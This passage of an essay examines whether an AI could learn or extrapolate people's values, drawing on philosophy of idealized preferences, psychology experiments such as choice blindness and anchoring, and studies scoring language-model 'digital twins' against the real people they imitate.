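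Carlsmith also describes a case that is harder to exclude than obvious brainwashing, in which a novel reliably turns readers into egoists without containing any falsehood or faulty logic. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her would call the change a corruption before reading the novel but an insight afterward. She can be certain that the novel would change her and still not know whether her fully informed self should have read it.

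Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves. At some point, Maya has to choose which of her possible selves to take as a guide, and no further fact about those selves can settle the choice. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that led to it.

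This resembles Buchanan's claim that people generate their preferences by choosing, but it does not require choices to be unpredictable. An AI might foresee which self Maya would choose if it asked her on Tuesday, and which she would choose after a month's thought. If the two differed, the AI would again need a reason to treat one as her real answer. Carlsmith admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. His argument is more convincing as an objection to relying on computed values than as a theory of how to choose them.

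### When different end points agree

On many questions, the order in which a person considers information and arguments may not affect where they end up. It usually doesn't when they are correcting simple mistakes of fact. Carlsmith himself doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium. How many important questions are like this is partly an empirical matter, and experiments with organized deliberation offer some evidence.

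Even where the order matters, the range of results can guide action. All three of Maya's end points give at least $20,000 to the charity and at least $20,000 to her relatives. If she died without finishing the will, an AI acting for her could safely honor both minimums but would have no good basis for dividing the remaining $60,000. If she were alive, it could let her decide how to divide the rest. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act only where extrapolated wishes agree would have the same effect if the AI applied it across different ways of reflecting as well as across different people.

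The designers still have to decide which ways of reflecting to include. If they include brainwashing, the end points may have nothing in common, and if they include only one order of arguments, they will mistake its single result for agreement. This is a value judgment, but a much easier one than choosing a single correct procedure, because people who disagree about which argument Maya should hear first can agree that nobody should drug her.

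Ordinary advice already relies on limited idealization. Sobel points out that visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be strange to refuse to do so because informed desires are alien. A parent who tells a child to try a new food also appeals to what the child would want with more experience. Neither the visitor nor the child needs a theory of the fully informed self, and both can reject the advice after tasting the food.

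An AI could extend this kind of advice in small steps, with the person approving each one before the next. Maya might let it correct her facts, then ask it for the best argument against her current plan. She would never have to hand her decision to a vastly more intelligent stranger. A long series of steps could still lead her to a conclusion she would now reject, since each step may change the standards she uses to judge the next. The AI could reduce this risk by showing her where other reasonable steps might lead while she can still change course.

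## Laboratory experiments on whether preferences exist before choice

Maya's will is an invented case, but real people's answers can also depend on how they are asked. Many psychologists conclude that people construct some preferences on the spot instead of reporting ones they already had. If so, the formation claim holds even for small everyday choices. But inconsistent answers alone do not show that people had no preference beforehand, because they may have expressed an existing one badly.

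### Choosing, pricing and arbitrary numbers

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. One pair offered either a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a $1 loss otherwise, or an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a $1.50 loss otherwise. Both gambles are worth about $3.85 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the gambles in several such pairs and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

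Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern at a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted even when students' answers affected their earnings.

An AI trying to learn which gamble a student preferred would get one answer from her choices and another from her prices. Later work suggests that this mismatch comes mostly from the prices. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. They found that about two thirds of the reversals came from people pricing the long shot above a sum they would accept instead of it, probably because they started from the size of the prize when setting a price. Most of these people may therefore have preferred one gamble all along and misstated that preference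 when they set prices.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number can affect how much people say they will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16.

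However, nearly all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one, whatever their digits were. They seem to have known which product they valued more, but not how many dollars each was worth. The same may be true when people weigh their work against their children.

Replications have generally found smaller effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods, although a 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate effect on average. Arbitrary numbers probably influence what people will pay, but usually by much less than the gap between $16 and $56 suggests.

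### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if they received the opposite of what they had chosen. According to *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland 2014), participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive in each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants failed to detect 308 of the 354 swaps (87%) and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

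Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, repeated the trick with moral opinions. Participants rated on a paper form how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. The form then secretly reversed two of the statements, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Scientific American reports that participants then read three statements aloud, including the two altered ones, and discussed their answers. About half did not detect the changes, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view on at least one statement.

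The false answers can also change what people think later. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, 140 participants answered political questions and then saw some of their answers reversed. They corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions were still shifted toward the false answers, more so among those who had argued for those answers. The team found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

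*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) raises the possibility that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. A team at the University of Tübingen showed 41 participants pairs of color photographs on a screen and swapped their choice in eight rounds. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. But after the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swapped rounds and rarely named a round without a swap. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, which suggests surprise.

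This is good evidence against assuming that participants who said nothing had missed the swap, but it does not refute the earlier findings. The Tübingen participants were guessing which photograph had scored higher in a contest, not reporting their own tastes. When the team used faces with another 23 people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, compared with more than 80% for the contest photographs. Unreported noticing also does not easily explain why political opinions were still different a week later.

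Accepting the wrong face may show only that someone had no strong preference between two similar faces. The lasting changes in opinion are a bigger problem for an AI that talks to people about their values. If it wrongly told Fred that he had always opposed some policy and asked him why, he might come to oppose it. His later agreement would then be poor evidence that the AI had been right about his original view.

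### When giving reasons changes the preference

Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" rests on the idea that more thinking brings people closer to what they want. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues ran several experiments in which a little more thinking seemed to take people further from what they wanted.

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands, according to a JoVE guide to repeating the experiment. Students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* gives the correlation as 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It fell to 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to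 take. Those who analyzed their reasons made choices that matched other students' evaluations of the courses less well.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard, since a student can reasonably like a jam that trained tasters dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore had people judge their own choices later. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Half of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were told, as if it were an afterthought, that they could take one home. Nobody watched them choose.

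Of the 21 women who had not analyzed their reasons, 20 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. About 25 days later, a caller who did not know which group each woman had been in asked her whether she still had her poster, whether she had hung it up, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much she would sell it for. The women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied on these measures combined, even though both groups had liked their posters equally on the day they chose them.

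Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down what was easiest to put into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for and against the paintings. They then adopted the attitude their reasons implied, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the written reasons. At home, they presumably stopped analyzing the poster and looked at it the way they usually looked at pictures.

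One result does not fit this explanation well. Women who analyzed their reasons but still chose a painting were also less satisfied than the others, with an average score of −0.10 compared with 0.23. If the dissatisfaction came from choosing a cat instead of a Monet, these women should have been as happy as the others. The comparison proves little, because the numbers are small and the women's own choices determined which group they were in. But analyzing reasons might have reduced their satisfaction in some way other than by leading them to choose the wrong kind of poster.

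If Wilson and colleagues are right, their experiment counts against the idea that people construct their preferences each time they choose, because the women's preference for the paintings existed before anyone asked about it and returned after the reasons had faded. They had trouble stating it, as Polanyi would have expected. Trying to state such knowledge can also make it harder to use. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face in words were worse at recognizing it afterward. More than twenty laboratories replicated this finding in 2014 when people described the face shortly before the recognition test.

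An AI that asked people to explain their values could therefore collect poor data and change the values themselves. It might learn more by observing which posters people keep on their walls. However, a few minutes of writing is clearly not idealized reflection. Wilson and colleagues note that thinking about how one feels, without trying to explain why, does not disrupt preferences in the same way. They also doubt that analyzing reasons would mislead anyone about a can opener, because the real reasons for liking one are easy to state. More time may not solve the problem, since in another of Wilson's studies, people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

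Knowledge may help more than time to think. Women who had taken few art courses scored −0.54 for satisfaction if they had analyzed their reasons and 0.21 if they hadn't. Among women who had taken more courses, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, but an earlier study of political attitudes found a similar pattern. Knowledgeable people gave reasons that fit together, so writing them down did not change their attitudes. This is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, which gives people knowledge as well as time to think. It also suggests that the order matters, because someone who reasons at length before learning enough may talk themselves out of a good judgment.

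### Purifying preferences

Behavioral economics studies how people's choices depart from standard theories of rational choice. Many behavioral economists treat these departures as mistakes and hope to recover people's underlying preferences. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of an idealized preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling the behavioral economists' approach preference purification.

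A 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the difficulty. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others first received the mug as a gift and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups faced the same choice of leaving with a mug or money. The difference apparently arises because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one.

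An economist could estimate that this aversion to losses multiplies the mug's value by about 2.3, divide it out, and report a true value of $3.12. Some economists have proposed similar corrections for doctors who must decide for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent survey answers. But the calculation assumes that the sellers made the error, and the inconsistency between the two figures doesn't establish which one to correct. The choosers might have failed to imagine how much they would enjoy having the mug, in which case $7.12 would be closer to the true value.

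Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists try to work out what the inner agent wants, but nobody has explained how this agent would form its preferences. To test this picture, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information, so he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, and his choice depends on the display as much as it did before.

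The argument is convincing about Joe, but it shows only that some preferences may have no purified version. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive of several tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also argues that purification does not need an inner agent if rationality means having attitudes that fit together. That answers the psychological objection, but the attitudes toward the mug could fit together at either price.

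The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which relies on a preference only where it stays the same when the choice is presented differently. Someone who values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as an owner would, in both roles, prefer the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug. The method gives no answer for amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. The same principle applies to the minimum shares in Maya's will.

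People can also remove some inconsistencies themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage once considered two choices. In the first, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people have the same two preferences, but Savage's own theory of rational choice rules out holding both.

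Savage pictured both choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 whichever option he takes, and in the second they pay nothing either way. The options therefore differ only on tickets 1 to 11. In both choices, one option pays $500,000 on all 11 of these tickets, while the other pays $2.5 million on ten and nothing on one. Savage decided that he should choose the same way both times, and changed his second answer.

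He regarded this as correcting an error, although changing his first answer instead would have made him equally consistent. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave students arguments for and against Savage's rule, and most of those who had broken it continued to do so. In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, however, many people said they wanted their choices to follow rules of this kind, and revised their choices after seeing that they had broken one. A preference revised in this way has some authority because the person has accepted both the rule and the correction. An AI could help by pointing out the conflict and leaving people to decide which answer to give up.

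### Hayek's problem for paternalists

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2009) apply Hayek's argument to governments that want to correct people's choices for their own good. They argue that a policymaker would have to know people's true preferences, how strong each bias is, what people already do to control it, how biases interact, how people would respond to the policy, and how all of this varies from person to person.

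In one of Rizzo and Whitman's examples, a man prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year. A year later, he prefers $85 immediately to $100 in another year. He seems to discount money by 10% for a year's delay when both dates are in the future, but by 20% when the earlier date is today. The later $100 is therefore worth $90 to him in the first choice, which is more than $85, but only $80 in the second. Economists often treat the more patient preference as the true one. Rizzo and Whitman reply that he would be just as consistent if he always used 20%, or any rate between 10% and 20%.

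They also cite the economist Joel Waldfogel's finding that people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts. If friends and relatives choose less well than the recipient, they argue, a distant official is unlikely to do better. But partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the recipients. This suggests that knowing someone well can supply much of the missing knowledge, and an AI with years of a person's messages and purchases might predict their tastes better than a sibling could.

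An AI could also overcome some of the other obstacles. A government has to impose the same tax on everyone, but Rizzo and Whitman cite a survey in which 29% of people gave too much weight to money now and 37% gave too much weight to money later. An AI could advise each of them differently. It might learn that a woman who eats dessert every weekend is following a diet that allows it. These obstacles come from dispersed knowledge, and more data about each person makes them easier to overcome. But more data would not help with the man and his $85 if there is no fact about which of his two preferences is the true one.

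In 2021, Sunstein suggested looking at what people choose when they are consistent, well informed, choosing actively, free of a particular bias and not distracted. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) reply that people who meet these conditions may differ from everyone else in other ways. For instance, people who understand retirement saving best tend to have higher incomes, so their choices may not show what a poor person would want after learning the same facts. An AI could make this mistake if it used the preferences of informed people to predict what an uninformed person would want if informed.

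Experimenters can avoid this problem by informing people themselves. The economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave car buyers clear information about fuel costs and made them pass a quiz on it, but this had no detectable effect on which cars they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, forgotten the information by the time they bought a car, or distrusted it. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that nobody can identify a true preference without removing every source of error, and that removing one may make matters worse if it was offsetting another. This standard of proof is too strict, because an estimate can improve without becoming perfect. Still, a choice people make after learning more is only partial evidence of what they would want under ideal conditions.

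### Familiar choices and new ones

Most of these experiments used mugs, jams, posters or gambles that participants had never seen and had little reason to care about. None tested whether people could be made to love their children less or give up their religion. The amount someone will pay for a keyboard may depend on a random number even if they have held the same moral convictions for twenty years.

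There are signs that preferences become steadier with experience and confidence. People who knew more about art seemed less likely to be misled by their own reasons, and the Tübingen participants objected to a swap more often when they had been confident in their choice. The economist John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were about as willing to exchange an item they had just received as to keep it, while inexperienced people mostly kept what they had. Hall's moral survey is the clearest evidence that preferences can be unsteady even on important subjects, though people can have an opinion on a public controversy without having thought much about it.

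An AI would need extrapolation most for questions that are new to the person, such as how to program a safe AI in Fred's case. These are also the questions on which he is least likely to have a settled preference that the AI could uncover. Years of education might give him a preference as stable as an art student's liking for Monet. But the art courses may have helped form that liking, and other courses might have produced a different, equally stable one. None of these experiments trained similar people in different ways to see whether they ended up wanting the same things.

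## Tests of AI simulations against the people they imitate

If people have steady preferences about familiar things, a model given enough information about someone should predict their answers to questions about those things. Researchers test this by giving a language model information about one person, asking it to answer new questions as that person would, and comparing its answers with the person's own. Some researchers call this kind of AI simulation a digital twin. Most of the tests concern the answers people give now.

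### Building a simulated person

The usual method is to describe a person in the prompt, without changing the language model. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses about 175 answers from each respondent to a European survey of people aged 50 and over. Its example prompt describes a 58-year-old woman in France who sometimes feels full of energy, then lists the rest of her answers. The researchers ask the model to predict her answer to a further question, such as how likely she thinks she is to reach a certain age. They leave her real answer out of the prompt and use it to score the prediction.

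Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected much richer material by having 1,052 US adults talk with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, with follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work, as well as a personality test and several games played for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In a November 2026 revision of the paper, the team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each participant from demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview, or the interview and survey answers together.

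The team removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are legitimate predictions, but they do not show that the model has inferred what anyone values.

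### Four ways to score a simulation

Exact match measures how often the simulation picks the same answer as the person. Because a near miss counts as completely wrong, researchers often score numerical scales by distance instead. They divide the gap between the two answers by the largest possible gap and subtract the result from 1. If a woman marks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulation marks 6, the simulation scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Distance scores can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. A program that marked 4 for everyone would average 0.71 even if people used every point on the scale equally often.

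Correlation across people measures whether simulations give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show how this correlation can improve when the distance between simulated and real answers does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics mark 2 and 4. Simulations based only on demographics might mark 3 for both, while simulations based on fuller data might mark 3 and 5. All four simulated answers are one point off, but only the simulations based on fuller data put the two people in the right order. The right order might be enough for a company that wants to know who is most likely to buy something, but an AI acting for one of these people would need that person's actual answer.

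Test-retest consistency is how often people give the same answer when researchers ask them again later. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by it to account for people's inconsistency. It is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit, because a simulation can match people's answers more often than they match their own. Suppose a man is torn about a question and answers yes 80% of the time. Two of his answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a simulation that always answers yes will match 80% of his answers.

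### What two hours of conversation add

On 150 GSS questions, Park and colleagues found that participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between these two figures each method closed.

| Method | Exact match | As a share of the retest figure | Share of the gap closed |
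|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The simulations with both interview and survey answers scored 72.8%, which is 92% of the retest figure of 79.5%. A guess that ignores the individual reaches 75% of the retest figure. The simulations beat that guess by 13.5 percentage points, or two thirds of the 20.2-point gap between the guess and the retest figure. This fraction may overstate their performance, because a very good model could score above 79.5%.

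Still, the interview and survey answers together improved on the simple guess by more than thirteen points, while demographics such as age, sex, race and party improved on it by only about one. For the fine-tuned version, the team further trained a smaller open model on other participants' data, including their answers to the same questions. This worked well only when the data included interviews and survey answers; with demographics alone, the model scored 62.2%. Decision trees, an older statistical method, scored 72.6% after learning from other participants' answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well without seeing how anyone else in the study had answered.

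Much of this information was easy to collect. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the interview simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy fell to 68.7%. The simulations' accuracy therefore depended mostly on what people reported about themselves. The GSS covers only things that people can put into words, so these results do not show that tacit knowledge of one's values is unimportant.

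Park and two co-authors have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data beforehand. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the full test.

### Choices with money at stake

The interviews did not help predict what people did in the games. The five games included the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Park and colleagues scaled the choices from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of the predictions. The error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those that also had the interview and survey answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting that every participant would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average.

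This failure is informative because the participants were not choosing at random. Their choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so they had fairly stable ways of playing that did not come through in two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire. They seem to have acted on preferences that they did not convey to the interviewer, perhaps because they could not describe them, did not want to admit them, or were never asked the right question.

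Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they behave when money or reputation is involved. The simulations also favored the highest-earning choices too strongly. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but mainly by making the simulations give the same overly generous answer for nearly everyone. Records of behavior, which online platforms collect on a huge scale, might supply what the interviews missed.

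### A broader test with weaker results

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team centered at Columbia University, built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and purchases, then repeated 88 of the questions. The twins averaged 71.7% accuracy on 17 tasks, mostly scored by how close their answers were to the person's. Random answers scored 59.2%, and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%. The twins therefore reached 88% of people's own score but closed 56% of the gap between random answers and that score. Random answers are a weaker comparison than the most common answer.

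Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they would be to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which had each person's answers to all 500 questions, had an average distance score of 0.748. Twins based on 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the difference could be due to chance. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all the twins' improvement over random answers therefore came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer.

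The full data helped to tell people apart. The average correlation across people was 0.20 with the full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, since it means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people. The correlation was much higher on some questions. On one about feeling a lack of control, the full data raised it from 0.11 to 0.56.

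### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. A distance score of 0.748 and an exact match of 72.8% look similar but measure different things. Peng and colleagues also point out that an earlier version of the Park study calculated correlations across the questions each person answered. A simulation can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone will accept or reject. To get their figure of 0.20, Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which removes this advantage.

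The scores probably do not explain all of the difference from 0.20. Park and colleagues now also estimate a correlation of 0.64 between the simulations and participants on GSS questions with ordered answers. Their method allows for the coarse answer categories, which usually raises the correlation, but this probably does not account for most of the difference.

The choice of model seems to matter less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the 17 tasks from *Twin-2K-500* with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. These scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, compared with 71.7% in the original study. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

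The results most likely differ because the questions did. GSS questions cover matters such as religion and work, on which many people have held settled positions for years. The simulations could also draw on each person's other answers to the same survey, and someone's view on one political issue is a good clue to their view on another. Participants in the Columbia studies saw new material, so fewer of them would have had a settled preference to predict, and much of the twins' data concerned personality and reasoning. In the Park study, the same model with the same interviews predicted attitudes well but choices in games badly, which supports this explanation.

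In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that an AI system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their publisher, the survey company Verasight, has an interest in showing that human respondents are still necessary. However, their result fits what the Columbia team found, which suggests that simulations are least reliable on unfamiliar questions.

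### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated people tend to be too similar to one another. In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were 0.25 away from those of the person it imitated, but only 0.18 from the model's answers with no personal information and 0.13 from those of a twin based on demographics. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely on stereotypes and underuse the other information they have.

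With better data, a simulation can agree more with the person it imitates than with a generic simulation. In the Park study, simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They still varied less than real people did, and their attitudes were too strongly correlated with their general ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 for the participants, 0.38 for these simulations, and 0.57 for those based on demographics.

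Some people are harder to simulate than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In the Park study, accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did, so fuller data may reduce this problem too.

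The twins' errors also pointed in a consistent direction. Peng and colleagues found that the twins expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of algorithms in hiring, and less concern about targeted advertising than the real participants did. In *Twin-2K-500*, about 45% of people supported increased deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

Simulations can understate or exaggerate the differences between groups. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), finds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) trace part of this to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. When they tested three open models on questions about economics, the differences between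 simulated groups were about 70% as large as the real ones before this training and about twice as large after it.

Simulated people vary too little and their attitudes fit together too well, so an AI that relied on simulations like these could underestimate what Yudkowsky called spread and muddle. It might then act where it should have waited. If it also exaggerated the differences between groups, it could miss agreement between them.

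Extrapolation also requires the AI to predict how someone would respond to new information or a new argument. In the Park study, participants completed five experiments in which different people received different versions of a situation. The simulations based on interview and survey answers typically overstated the effects of these differences by a factor of about five, although they were good at predicting which experiments would have larger effects. Five experiments are too few to establish how general this is. But if simulated people overreact to arguments in the same way, an AI that gave a simulated Fred a new argument would expect the real Fred to change his mind far more than he actually would.

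### Twins that reason better than people

Twins are also often more rational and better informed than the people they imitate. Most people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations shift toward a number they have just seen, but 98.8% of the twins in *Twin-2K-500* gave the correct answer of 54. Toubia and colleagues also tested a variant of the gambles on which Savage had contradicted himself. People's choices were split and depended on which version they saw, while every twin took the safer gamble.

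Twins may reproduce a bias if it is famous. People tend to stay with the default option. The twins in the Columbia studies showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment, but did not show it in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on accounts of the classic experiment. It may therefore have repeated what researchers reported about people in general instead of predicting the individual.

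The twins ignored irrelevant numbers that swayed people, but they also opposed deportations that many of those people supported. Someone interested in idealized preferences might see the first difference as an advantage, because a twin that ignores irrelevant numbers resembles what the person would be like if they "thought faster", and Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as improved humans. But the improvement comes from the model, and a researcher can't tell from the twins' answers alone whether a difference is a correction the person would accept or an opinion the model has substituted for theirs.

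For example, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Toubia and colleagues treat refusal as a bias against taking action. But as they describe the question, the vaccine is riskier than going without it for anyone with less than a 50% chance of catching the flu, so some people who refused may have reasoned better than their twins.

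To test whether a twin predicts what a person would conclude on reflection, researchers could give the person the relevant facts and arguments and time to think, then see whether their answer moves toward the twin's. None of the studies described here did this.

### Answers that people gave later

A few studies have used older information to predict newer answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used data from a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years. They gave models each person's answers from before 2023 and asked the models to predict that person's answers to other questionnaires in 2023 and 2024. On the main questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information and 50.7% with background facts such as age and household type. Adding a profile and the most relevant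 earlier answers raised this to 53.1%, a gain of only 2.4 percentage points over background facts alone.

The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike, and for people whose answers were typical. They did worst for people with unusual answers, so an AI that acted on such predictions would serve these people less well than typical people.

This study tests predictions against later answers, but it does not show that a model can predict a change of mind. A model can correctly predict a man's religious views in 2023 from his answers in 2019 just because his views stayed the same. To test the kind of prediction that matters for extrapolation, researchers would have to score the model separately on people whose views had changed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that long-running panels are valuable for building twins because they record changes in people's opinions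 and lives as well as their answers at one moment.

Limited evidence suggests that simulations make little use of information about the date and recent events. Zhang and Ma simulated members of a panel surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the model the date and describing recent events changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for three of the four models they tested, even though the models usually recognized the dates and events. Either people's answers depended little on those events, or the models did not infer how the events would affect each person.

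*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tests simulations of public figures over a longer period. It uses interviews with 1,000 well-known people, with an average of 11.5 hours per person. For 100 of them, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 material from older interviews and compared its answers with what the person said in the most recent ones. AI judges rated the similarity from 1 to 5. With only the person's name, the model averaged between 2.2 and 3.3, depending on the judge, and adding 100 relevant earlier answers raised this by 0.25 to 0.40. The improvement may be modest partly because GPT-4.1 already had a lot of information about famous people. The score also covers everything they talked about, including their careers, so it is not mainly a measure of how well the model predicted their values.

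For groups, it is hard to improve on the assumption that little will change. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained to predict how much each group's answers differ from the national result, which it is given. On surveys conducted after the release of the language model it was built on, its predictions put about 4.6% of answers in the wrong category. Assuming that each group still differed from the national result as it had in the previous survey reduced this to about 4.1%. General-purpose models did slightly better, at 3.7% to 3.9%. Imam's company sells simulations based on the model, which makes the unfavorable comparison more credible. But most of these questions repeated earlier ones, and every method used the new national result, so none had to predict how the country as a whole would change.

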